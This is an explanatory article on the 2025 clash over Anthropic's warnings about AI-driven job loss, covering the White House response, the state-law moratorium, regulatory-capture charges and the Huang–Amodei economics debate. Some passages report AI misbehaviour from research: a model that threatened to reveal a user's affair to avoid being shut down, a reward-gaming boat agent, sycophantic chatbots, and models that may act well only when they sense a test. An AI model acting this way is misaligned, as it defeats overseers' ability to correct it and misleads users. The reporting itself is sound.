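# The 2025 backlash against Anthropic's public warnings about AI risk and job loss

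## The people, the politics and the order of events

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic fell out publicly with the White House and part of its own industry over its leaders' statements about AI. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected this forecast in June. In October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would favour it.

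Company leaders seldom talk this way about what they sell. Executive candor means publicly saying what one believes about the harms of one's own company's product, even when the message is unwelcome. What an executive loses and what anyone gains by doing this depend partly on whether candor is the right word for Anthropic's warnings, which critics took for lobbying.

### The people and their interests

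Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude. Like OpenAI and Google, it is a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Amodei co-founded it after working as a research scientist at Google Brain and as vice president of research at OpenAI. When he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, the host introduced him with that history, then put to him the cynic's view that "mission first" was all marketing. The suspicion is natural, because Amodei was selling the technology he warned about. Jack Clark, another co-founder and a former technology journalist, headed Anthropic's policy work, so persuading governments was part of his job.

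Huang co-founded Nvidia, whose chips train and run most of the leading AI models. Nvidia earns more when everyone builds more AI, and in 2025 it also wanted to sell chips to China, which Anthropic wanted the US government to prevent. That July, Anthropic objected to the administration's decision to allow exports of the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Its argument was based on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, which limits how much computing a model can do while it works on a task. No Chinese-made chip matched the H20 on that measure. Huang and Amodei therefore had a commercial dispute as well as their disagreement about jobs.

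Sacks, an early PayPal executive turned investor, was the White House "AI and crypto czar" when he attacked Anthropic in October 2025. Trump named him in December 2024, and he held the post from the start of the new term in January 2025 until 26 March 2026. At the time of the attack he was also a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded in 2017. He could hold both positions because he was a "special government employee", a category for temporary staff who may work at most 130 days in any twelve months. The cap applies to days worked, as the Reuters reporter Bose explained, so he could stay in the post for fourteen months. In a September letter about the arrangement, Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out that such employees are subject to looser ethics rules and may take private pay for time they spend on government work.

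Bose noted that Sacks presided over a loosening of the limits on AI chip shipments to China, a policy Nvidia wanted and Anthropic fought. After leaving the post, Sacks remained co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, and The Daily Signal listed Huang among the council's members. Each of the main parties therefore had something to gain from its own position, though this doesn't make Sacks's charge against Anthropic false.

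### What the White House thought of AI warnings

President Biden's order of October 2023 required AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set a new policy, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan and made Sacks's office one of the three in charge.

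Vice President JD Vance told foreign governments at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The full speech, in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), contains two further arguments that matter more for what followed. Vance said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already had the advantage, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. He also said that AI "is not going to replace human beings" and that the AI leaders who talked about replacing workers "really miss the point".

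That was three months before Amodei made the job forecast that caused the uproar. The administration had already settled its view of Anthropic's messages on jobs and regulation.

Other officials made similar statements. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collects several examples. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The center continued to test models for national security risks and Anthropic continued to work with it, so practice changed less than tone.

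### The state-law moratorium

With Biden's order gone and no general AI law from Congress, regulation fell to the states. About 1,000 state bills on AI were pending or already law in May 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. House Republicans responded with a clause in Trump's budget bill that would bar states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including existing laws.

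The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, report the arguments on both sides. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium the year before. He told a House hearing that costly and contradictory state rules would crush small developers in particular, and that a pause would let a national market grow. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that the industry had "fooled us once" and that a ban on state rules would leave workers and children exposed to its worst players.

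Most of the industry supported the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta made it their top priority and that Sacks and Kratsios backed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

Amodei broke ranks on 5 June by opposing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a *New York Times* article. Semafor pointed out that it appeared a week after the job forecast. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reproduces much of its argument. Amodei called the reasons for a moratorium understandable, since inconsistent state laws could be a burden and could weaken the country against China. But he considered ten years "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two. He described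 a stress test in which Anthropic's newest model, facing replacement, threatened to expose a user's affair unless the user called off the shutdown. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead, which would require developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models and to disclose what they had done about the results. States could pass narrow laws on the same pattern, which a national standard would later replace.

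Amodei's position was therefore closer to Altman's than the headlines made it seem. Both ultimately wanted a single set of national rules. They disagreed about what should happen until Congress wrote those rules. During that time, a moratorium would mean, in Amodei's words, "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

The first accusations of self-interest came within days. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the magazine that the blackmail test was "very contrived" and that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome in themselves. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency, to audits, algorithmic assessments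 and in some cases criminal penalties, so defending the states' freedom to legislate meant defending those bills too. Amodei's article had asked for mild state laws, but it offered no way of stopping harsh ones. However, Microsoft and Meta, the largest incumbents, were lobbying to have no state rules, which counts against the view that state regulation would mainly protect incumbents.

In the Senate, the clause was subject to the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of budget bills. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get certain federal broadband money. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

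Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the Republican critics, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted some state laws, and then she pulled out. Cruz suggested a voice vote, but according to Axios (2025) Blackburn insisted on a recorded one. After 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

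The margin overstates how solid the opposition was. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Cruz himself voted to remove the clause, and that Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against removal. Cruz maintained that his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had continued to support it. After the deal collapsed, senators had little reason to go on record supporting a clause that could no longer pass.

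The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted Amodei's article ninth in a list that also included the Teamsters union and the National Conference of State Legislatures. But neither Axios nor Brown and O'Brien mentioned Amodei when they explained the result. They credited governors, state officials, parents' groups and Blackburn.

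Supporters of a moratorium promised to try again. When the White House published its action plan in July, Anthropic praised much of it, including faster permits for data centers and more research on AI safety. But it repeated that it would oppose any ban on state laws if the federal government failed to act.

### Regulatory capture, and why a firm might ask for rules

Critics accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, the economic term for an industry or company shaping regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules that burden smaller rivals. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, applied the term directly to Amodei.

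The toy industry offers an example from outside AI. In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toymaker, recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that required independent laboratories to test children's products. Mattel, which had lobbied on the law, then got the regulator's permission to use its own laboratories. Small workshops that made wooden toys had no laboratories and faced the cost of outside testing until Congress eased the rule for small producers in 2011. The danger from lead paint was real, but the burden of the law still fell most heavily on firms that had not caused the problem.

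Safety rules can burden small companies more than large ones because many compliance costs are fixed. Writing a safety policy, running the tests and paying the lawyers takes a small fraction of a large company's revenue but may use up a small company's profit. Vance made this argument in Paris about the European Union's privacy law, which he said left smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs".

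A firm can have other reasons to ask for regulation. It may want one national rule instead of fifty state ones, as Altman did. It may fear that a competitor's accident will turn the public against the whole industry. It may already take precautions that its rivals skip, and want the law to bind everyone so that being careful no longer puts it at a disadvantage. Or its leaders may believe the danger is real.

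These motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Anthropic already published its safety tests voluntarily and asked Congress to make publication compulsory. A company would ask for that whether it wanted to hamper its rivals or worried that they were careless. The details of a rule are better evidence of motive than the request for one, especially which companies it exempts and whether it imposes any new burden on the firm that asked for it.

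### Timeline, May to December 2025

- 22 May: The House passes the budget bill with the state-law moratorium in it.
- 28 May: The news site Axios publishes Amodei's job forecast.
- 5 June: Amodei's article against the moratorium appears in the *New York Times*.
- 11 June: Huang rejects the job forecast at a technology fair in Paris.
- 1 July: The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium.
- 4 July: Trump signs the budget bill without it.
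- 23 July: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and Anthropic replies the same day.
- 8 September: Anthropic becomes the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, a California bill on AI safety disclosure, as KQED reports.
- 29 September: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53.
- 13 October: Clark publishes an essay on why he fears the technology he helps to build.
- 14 October: Sacks responds by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture through fear-mongering.
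- 21 October: Amodei answers with a public statement on Anthropic's relations with the administration.
- 11 December: Trump signs an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Within nine days, Amodei made the job forecast and attacked a measure that the White House wanted. Clark's essay came two weeks after California enacted a law that Anthropic had supported. By October, an official could therefore have resented Anthropic for what its leaders said about AI or for what the company did in Washington and Sacramento. Only a penalty for the leaders' statements would be a consequence of executive candor, since any company that lobbies risks being penalized for it.

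## Amodei's and Clark's case for warning the public

Most of the quarrel over jobs goes back to one sentence in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from an interview Amodei gave shortly after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. Paraphrasing him, the reporters wrote that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. Amodei himself spoke more loosely of a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget is balanced "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He later stood by the paraphrase, and in January 2026 he restated the part about entry-level jobs himself in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI.

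### What the forecast claims

The loss of junior office jobs and the rise in unemployment are separate predictions, and either could come true without the other. If half the junior posts in finance, law, consulting and technology disappeared, but the people who would have held them found other work, perhaps for less money, unemployment would hardly move. The official rate also counts only people looking for a job, so a graduate who gives up and goes back to university doesn't raise it.

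An unemployment rate of 20% would take much more than a bad market for graduates. The US labour force was about 170 million people in mid-2025, with a little over 4% of them unemployed. Reaching 10% would mean around 10 million more people out of work, and reaching 20% around 27 million more. If all of these losses came from eliminating half of entry-level white-collar jobs, the country would need 20 to 54 million such jobs to start with, and the upper figure is about a third of everyone employed. The 20% figure is therefore plausible only if the losses spread well beyond entry-level workers. Amodei gave no count of the jobs at issue, no definition of "entry-level" and no model connecting the job losses to the unemployment rate.

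Amodei gave no probability for his forecast, and "could" covers anything from a remote chance to a likely one. In September 2025, in remarks on stage in Washington that appear in Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025), he said that when progress is this fast "you can't be sure", but that the outcome was "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic felt it had to warn people. The closest he came to giving a figure was in early 2025, before the forecast. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he was 70 or 80% confident that within about two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do remotely. That figure was about what AI will be able to do, and he put no number on whether employers would cut jobs as a result.

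The press soon simplified the forecast. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, changed "one to five years" to "within five years" on the day the interview appeared. A day later, Duffy, in the CNN article *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment*, reported the forecast's worst case, unemployment of "as much as 20%", and calculated that this would be a fivefold increase. Both reporters kept the word "could".

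### How the jobs would disappear

Amodei expected AI to move from helping people with their work to doing it for them. He told CNN that about 60% of the use of Anthropic's models was to help people and 40% was to do the work for them, and that the second share was growing. Agents, AI systems that carry out a long task by themselves instead of answering one question at a time, would complete the shift. Anthropic said its newest model could work alone for almost seven hours.

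According to the Axios article, employers would then stop opening new positions, stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the remaining staff with agents. Beginners would suffer first because AI already handles their tasks. In Maruf, *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*, Amodei gives the examples of summarizing a document, turning a pile of sources into a report and writing computer code, and compares AI at these tasks to "a smart college student".

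Firms could cut many junior jobs without a single layoff by not replacing staff who leave or are promoted. If a quarter of a firm's junior staff leave or are promoted each year and the firm replaces none of them, fewer than half the junior jobs remain after three years. If it replaces half of them, about half the jobs remain after five years. Applicants lose out, and they can't easily tell an AI-related hiring freeze from an ordinary one. This fits Amodei's worry that the public would notice late, but it fits less well with the article's claim that companies would make the change "almost overnight", because job losses of this kind are gradual.

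Axios supported the story with recent cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike. It quoted only CrowdStrike as naming AI among its reasons, so the list is weak evidence that agents were already replacing anyone. More relevantly, Axios disclosed that its own managers had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before they could get approval to fill it. That is the first stage of the mechanism at one employer, though Axios didn't say how many posts the rule had eliminated.

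### The remedies and the token tax

"The first step is warn," Amodei told Axios. He had set up the Anthropic Economic Index, which publishes data on how people in different occupations use Claude, and he hoped competitors would release similar data. Axios also listed proposals drawn from its talks with Anthropic and others: teaching workers to use AI in their current jobs, briefing members of Congress properly, and debating retraining and redistribution before the need became urgent.

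Amodei's most concrete idea was a "token tax". Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models process, and AI companies usually bill by the token. Despite the name, he described a tax on revenue, with perhaps 3% of the money a company makes from people using a model going to the government for redistribution. He pointed out that this was against his own economic interest.

Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. A 3% tax would raise $1 trillion in a year only if AI revenue reached about $33 trillion, more than the output of the US economy in 2025. Amodei later imagined revenue of about $3 trillion a year for AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps makers of AI applications combined. A 3% tax on that would raise $90 billion a year, or between about $3,300 and $9,000 for each of the 10 to 27 million additional unemployed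 people his forecast implies. The rate would have to be several times higher to replace a salary.

Amodei also worried that job loss could weaken democracy. He told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because the economy needs their work. Government payments could replace lost wages, but they wouldn't restore this leverage, because people without jobs have no work to withhold.

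Anthropic became more cautious about the tax as its proposals became more detailed. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which the company published on the day Sacks attacked it, presented nine groups of policy ideas, mostly from outside experts. One idea, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, was a tax on tokens or computing power. Anthropic wrote that such taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would cut into its revenue, and listed them under scenarios of moderate disruption.

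In June 2026, Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework sorted the company's proposals by the level of unemployment (Anthropic, 2026). At about 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast, Anthropic wanted longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries and government measures to slow displacement. It considered levies on AI use only for unemployment above historical peaks, as one of several options it was "not yet ready to advocate". Amodei had called one such levy, the token tax, "a reasonable solution" in May 2025. He still favoured taxing the industry in some form. Fortune (2026) reported that, in an essay in June 2026, he suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income.

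### Why he thought he had to speak

Amodei argued that the people who build AI know more than the public about where it is heading, that they have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that early warning lets workers and governments prepare. All three claims are plausible, but they need more support than he gave them in the interview.

AI companies know things about AI that outsiders don't, because they see models months before release and can watch what customers do with them. But the job-loss forecast depends on what employers will do. In early 2025, Amodei told the CFR audience that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In November, CBS News reported that Claude wrote 90% of Anthropic's own code, so the prediction came true a little late, at a company likely to adopt AI coding before most others. Yet Amodei had also said that programmers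 would become more productive for as long as some part of the work still needed a human. An accurate forecast of what AI can do may therefore be a poor guide to employment. Anthropic acknowledged this uncertainty in its October policy post: "We are uncertain, and so are external experts."

Some experts backed him. Korinek told Duffy that although the economy has always created new jobs, intelligent machines could do the new ones too, and would probably learn them faster than people. Anthropic's October post lists Korinek as a member of its Economic Advisory Council, so he is not entirely independent.

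A person can sincerely report a guess, but listeners need to know that it is a guess, and little in the interview beyond the word "could" made that clear. Amodei's statement in September that "you can't be sure" was more candid but got far less attention. Axios also reported that other AI executives had expressed the same fear in private. If so, Amodei was saying publicly what his peers would not, but Axios named none of them, so nobody can check how closely they agreed with his numbers.

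Tracey Follows, a futurist who runs a consultancy, told Duffy that Amodei's message was partly truth-telling and partly reputation management. If mass unemployment came, she said, Anthropic could not be blamed, because "they warned people". Amodei admitted to Axios that warning about AI while building it was contradictory. He argued that no one company can stop the technology ("I don't think we can stop this bus," he told CNN), so the useful thing left is to steer it, and that workers are slightly better off for knowing. That argument holds only if Anthropic could not slow AI down by slowing itself down, since a warning would otherwise be a poor substitute for doing so.

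The value of an early warning depends on who receives it. Amodei advised ordinary people to learn to use AI, and told CNN that those who are not "blindsided" have a much better chance of adapting. But he later argued that AI would take over junior work in finance, law and consulting at the same time. If it does, a trainee analyst who has heard the warning will have few other fields to move to. Governments can do more with a warning. Anthropic noted in its framework that many US states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that buckled during the pandemic. Replacing them takes years, so that work has to come before the layoffs. A warning can also do harm, because an employer who reads that competitors will soon replace their junior staff with AI may freeze hiring to keep up.

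Amodei asked sceptics to consider, "Well, what if they're right?" If he was wrong, the country would have prepared unnecessarily, but if he was right and nobody listened, millions of people would lose their livelihoods without help. On this reasoning, the second outcome is so much worse that even a fairly small probability of it justifies speaking out. How much more it justifies depends on what the preparation would cost. Better data on hiring is cheap and would be useful even if he was wrong. A new tax system would be expensive and hard to justify if he was wrong, so the case for it depends heavily on how likely he was to be right, which the argument doesn't include. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, rejected even the milder conclusion at the September event. Axios reported his view that people who assume government must look after every displaced worker underestimate how resourceful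 workers and private companies are.

### Clark's creature and the boat that never finished

Clark warned the public about a different danger, AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend and cannot explain. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley and then published. It opens with a child who sees menacing shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark argued that with AI, the light comes on and the shapes turn out to be real creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and accused unnamed people of spending heavily to convince the public that it is only a tool.

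The image reflects how developers make these systems. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually trace why it did something. Developers train a language model with an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, so no engineer chooses those numbers individually. Clark compared the process to growing something. Developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it afterwards.

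Clark's example of how this goes wrong comes from a December 2016 blog post that he and Amodei wrote when they both worked at OpenAI. It described a program learning to play a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a score serves as the reward. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the score also rose when the boat hit certain objects on the course, and training strengthened whatever behaviour raised the score. The program ended up steering the boat in circles and never finished the race. The boat hit the same high-scoring barrel again and again, bounced off walls and caught fire. Clark recalled that Amodei loved the result because "it explains the safety problem". Developers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something that usually goes along with it, and training then strengthens behaviour that earns the reward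 without achieving the goal.

Clark then argued that a language model trained to be helpful is no different from the boat. That is too strong, because the boat program had a single crude score, while chatbot developers combine many signals and correct faults between versions. But the same kind of failure does occur in chatbots. People like agreement, so training on their approval can produce flattery. Clark contrasted the way he talks down a friend who announces wild plans during manic episodes with a chatbot that replies "you're absolutely right!" The same issue of his newsletter covered a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study in which 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, including when the users mentioned deceiving someone.

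His newest evidence was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released a few weeks earlier. Its system card, a report on testing that a developer publishes with a model, recorded a jump in signs of situational awareness. These signs are behaviour suggesting that a model has information about its own circumstances, such as that it is an AI or that someone is testing it. This is a problem for safety work because a model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well only during the test.

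Clark described the change more dramatically, writing that the pile of clothes was beginning to move and that he was sure it was "coming to life". In a preamble he added that his case did not depend on whether AI is sentient. The behaviour frightened him because nobody could fully explain or predict it. Most of the essay holds up without assuming sentience. The exception is a passage in which he reasons that a system that is "increasingly self-aware" will "surely" come to think about how it wants its successors to be designed, though he conceded that no system did this yet.

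Clark ended the essay by saying that people who worry about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and that those who worry about children's safety or misaligned AI should force companies to monitor for these problems and publish what they find. This answers part of the objection to Amodei's argument. If AI companies know more than everyone else, requiring them to hand over the evidence is better than taking their word for it. Anthropic's Economic Index was voluntary and covered only the company's own customers. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic called for reporting requirements on all AI developers, including itself.

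Clark also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". People who already suspected Anthropic of using fear to get regulation could see the remark as support, and Sacks made that accusation the next day.

### AI as a "general labor substitute"

Amodei returned to jobs on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in November 2025. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* repeats the forecast about entry-level work, with a five-year limit, but the words it quotes from him are milder. "Without intervention", he said, it was hard to imagine that there wouldn't be "some significant job impact", and he worried that it would be broader and faster than with earlier technology. Because this warning is conditional, both his supporters and his critics will be able to say that events proved them right if governments intervene and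 the jobs survive.

Critics called Anthropic's approach "safety theater". Amodei replied that people could already verify some of its claims, that others would depend on the future, and that some would turn out wrong. Interviewer Anderson Cooper also asked who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and took this as a reason for regulation (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

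The reasoning that the Axios interview lacked arrived in January 2026. In his essay Amodei began with farming, to explain why machines have not caused lasting unemployment before. When a machine takes over 90% of a job, a worker can spend all day on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much, so wages tend to rise. When machines eventually do nearly everything, people move to other work. Most Americans once lived on farms, and their descendants went to factories and then offices. He said he would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, for four reasons:

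- **Speed.** In two years AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers. People cannot retrain that fast.
- **Breadth.** Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so someone who loses one can normally move to another. AI threatens all of them together, along with whatever new jobs might replace them.
- **Ability.** AI seems to advance from the level of weak performers to that of strong ones. Workers can learn a new skill, but they can't easily become more intelligent.
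- **Gaps.** People keep their jobs when machines leave some part of the work undone. AI developers look for these gaps and train the next model to fill them.

Together these make AI what Amodei called a "general labor substitute for humans" rather than a replacement for particular jobs. The point about breadth matters most to his argument, because displaced farmers could move into other kinds of work, and a general substitute could do that work too. The point about ability fits his forecast poorly, because entry-level office workers are mostly young graduates who lack experience rather than intelligence, and they could still gain experience if employers hired them.

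Amodei also answered several objections, including the suggestion that people will move to physical work. He replied that machines already do much of this work and that AI will speed up the development of robots. He was less sure about jobs that benefit from a human touch, but doubted that they could employ nearly everyone.

The objection from comparative advantage is harder to answer. Economists have long held that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. For example, a person might write one report or handle two client calls in an hour, while an AI system could do a thousand of either. The AI gives up one report for each call it handles, but the person gives up only half a report, so it makes sense to leave some calls to the person. Amodei accepted the logic but doubted that it would protect anyone's living. The person's hour saves the AI system one five-hundredth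 of an hour. If AI time costs a dollar an hour, the person's work is worth a fifth of a cent. If computing power is so scarce that AI time costs $10,000 an hour, the same work is worth $20. His answer therefore depends on AI labour being plentiful and cheap.

Others objected that companies adopt new technology slowly, and Amodei agreed. He thought AI capable of most human work might be only one or two years away, but his estimate for entry-level jobs was one to five years because employers would need longer to use it. Some critics had thought he meant that AI was already displacing workers, and he agreed with them that it probably wasn't. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics still saw no material rise in US unemployment from AI, according to Fortune (2026).

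The window closes in May 2030, counting from the Axios interview. Amodei's essay was less clear about what would have to happen by then. He recalled predicting that AI "could displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but left out the unemployment figure. In a footnote, he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of them. "Will" is stronger than "could", but "disrupt" is much weaker than "wipe out", since a law firm can disrupt its junior staff's jobs by giving them entirely different work without eliminating any.

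## Huang's case that the job forecast is wrong and self-serving

Two weeks after the job forecast appeared, Huang answered a question about it at a press briefing during VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. He said he "pretty much" disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. Nolan (2025) reported the same day, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*, that Huang also argued companies hire more people when they become more productive, so AI will not cause mass unemployment. Huang questioned Amodei's motive too, saying Amodei believes AI is "so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. Either claim could be true without the other, since a forecaster's motive does not determine whether the forecast is correct.

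### Ideas, tasks and jobs

In Paris, Huang said that everybody's job would change, some jobs would become obsolete and many new ones would appear. "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people," he said. This is false as a general rule. American farms became far more productive during the twentieth century but now employ a small fraction of the people they once did.

He made the argument better a month later on CNN (2025), when Fareed Zakaria asked him about Amodei's forecast. He said productivity gains lead to job losses "if the world runs out of ideas". A company whose staff can do twice as much could make the same things with half the people, or keep everyone and take on work it couldn't do before. Huang expected companies to take on more, and pointed out that productivity and employment had risen together for 300 years, including the 60 years of computers.

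In 2026 he added a distinction between a job and its tasks. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him telling start-up founders in July, "The job of a person has a purpose, and that purpose has many tasks." He argues that AI can take over tasks while the purpose, and with it the job, remains. A software engineer's task is to write code, but the purpose is to solve problems and find unmet needs. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) reports his complaint that pessimists treat the demand for code as fixed at, say, a billion lines a day, when the world needs a trillion. On those figures, demand could grow a thousandfold, and the number of engineers would grow too if AI raised each engineer's output by less than that.

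Huang's main example was radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. But the number of practising radiologists grew by about 12% from 2010 to 2022, according to a study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Huang said this happened because hospitals had a backlog of patients, so reading scans faster let them admit more people and hire more staff. Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly.

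The radiology example shows how badly an expert can misjudge a job by looking at only one of its tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, which software that reads scans does not do. The example is weaker evidence that AI creates jobs, because half of the twelve-year period came before Hinton's prediction and the US population grew by roughly 8% over the full period.

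Amodei had spoken of AI eliminating half of entry-level office jobs, but Huang often argued against a bigger claim. In Paris he said Amodei believed that "everyone will lose their jobs". In July 2026 he told Axios (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" to say AI would destroy "half of the American jobs". He also called the entry-level claim "ridiculous" in the interview Ma covered, but there he defended the demand for software engineers in general and said little about beginners.

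### When cheaper work creates jobs

Whether Huang is right about a particular industry depends largely on how much more its customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand. A 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1.5% if the elasticity is 1.5, and by about 0.5% if it is 0.5.

In a hypothetical accounting business, 100 accountants prepare 10,000 tax returns a year. AI doubles the number of returns each accountant can prepare, and competition forces the business to halve its price. If the price elasticity of demand is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. Each accountant can now prepare twice as many returns, so the business needs half as many accountants as that increase in sales would otherwise require.

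| Price elasticity | Returns sold | Accountants needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14,142 | 71 | −29% |
| 1.0 | 20,000 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 28,284 | 141 | +41% |

The same improvement in productivity therefore creates jobs if the elasticity is above 1 and destroys them if it is below 1. Demand for food has low elasticity, because people don't eat twice as much when food costs half as much. Demand for software may have high elasticity, as Huang believes, since many small firms would commission programs they can't afford today.

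The bottom row is an example of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Each unit of power needed less coal and so cost less, and factories bought so much more power that total coal use rose. Ma reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, predicts that cheaper services in law, accounting and consulting will likewise lead to more firms and more workers. This assumes an elasticity above 1 in those fields. The coal example can't establish that, because a household that pays half as much for a tax return still needs only one.

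Elasticity can also change as a market fills up. The economist James Bessen has traced this in American cotton weaving. In the nineteenth century, machines greatly increased the cloth each weaver could produce, yet the number of weavers rose because most people owned few clothes and bought more as the price fell. Once customers had plenty of cloth, further improvements cut jobs. "Running out of ideas" loosely describes that point, although customers stop wanting more of one product well before anyone runs out of ideas for others.

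Two more conditions have to hold before the accounting business hires anyone. First, it has to pass its savings on to customers. If it cuts the price by only a quarter and keeps the rest as profit, sales rise by 54% even at an elasticity of 1.5, and the number of accountants falls by 23%. Second, the extra returns have to need accountants. Jevons's more efficient engines still burned coal, so more engine power meant more coal. If AI can prepare a return from start to finish, selling more returns takes more computing power but no more people. Huang and Amodei's main disagreement is over this second condition, because Huang assumes that people will remain necessary to each job's purpose, while Amodei expects AI to take over the remaining parts one after another.

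Two of Huang's remarks in his CNN interview hinted at this difficulty. He said the world was short of 30 to 40 million skilled workers and suggested filling those jobs with robots, which would help the economy grow but would not directly employ anyone who had lost an office job. He also agreed with Zakaria that AI would supply new ideas as well, but a company whose AI can think of new projects and carry them out doesn't obviously need more staff.

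### Speed and beginners

Even if Huang is right about total employment in the long run, the job forecast could still come true, because it was about one group of workers over a few years.

Companies can cut staff faster than markets can grow. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, suppose AI doubles each accountant's output this year but customers take five years to respond to lower prices. The business at first needs only 50 accountants to prepare its 10,000 returns, and it doesn't need 141 until the end of the five years. That later growth does little for someone who loses a job in the first year. Huang's 300 years of history contain many such periods, which the average doesn't show, while Amodei's forecast covered one to five years.

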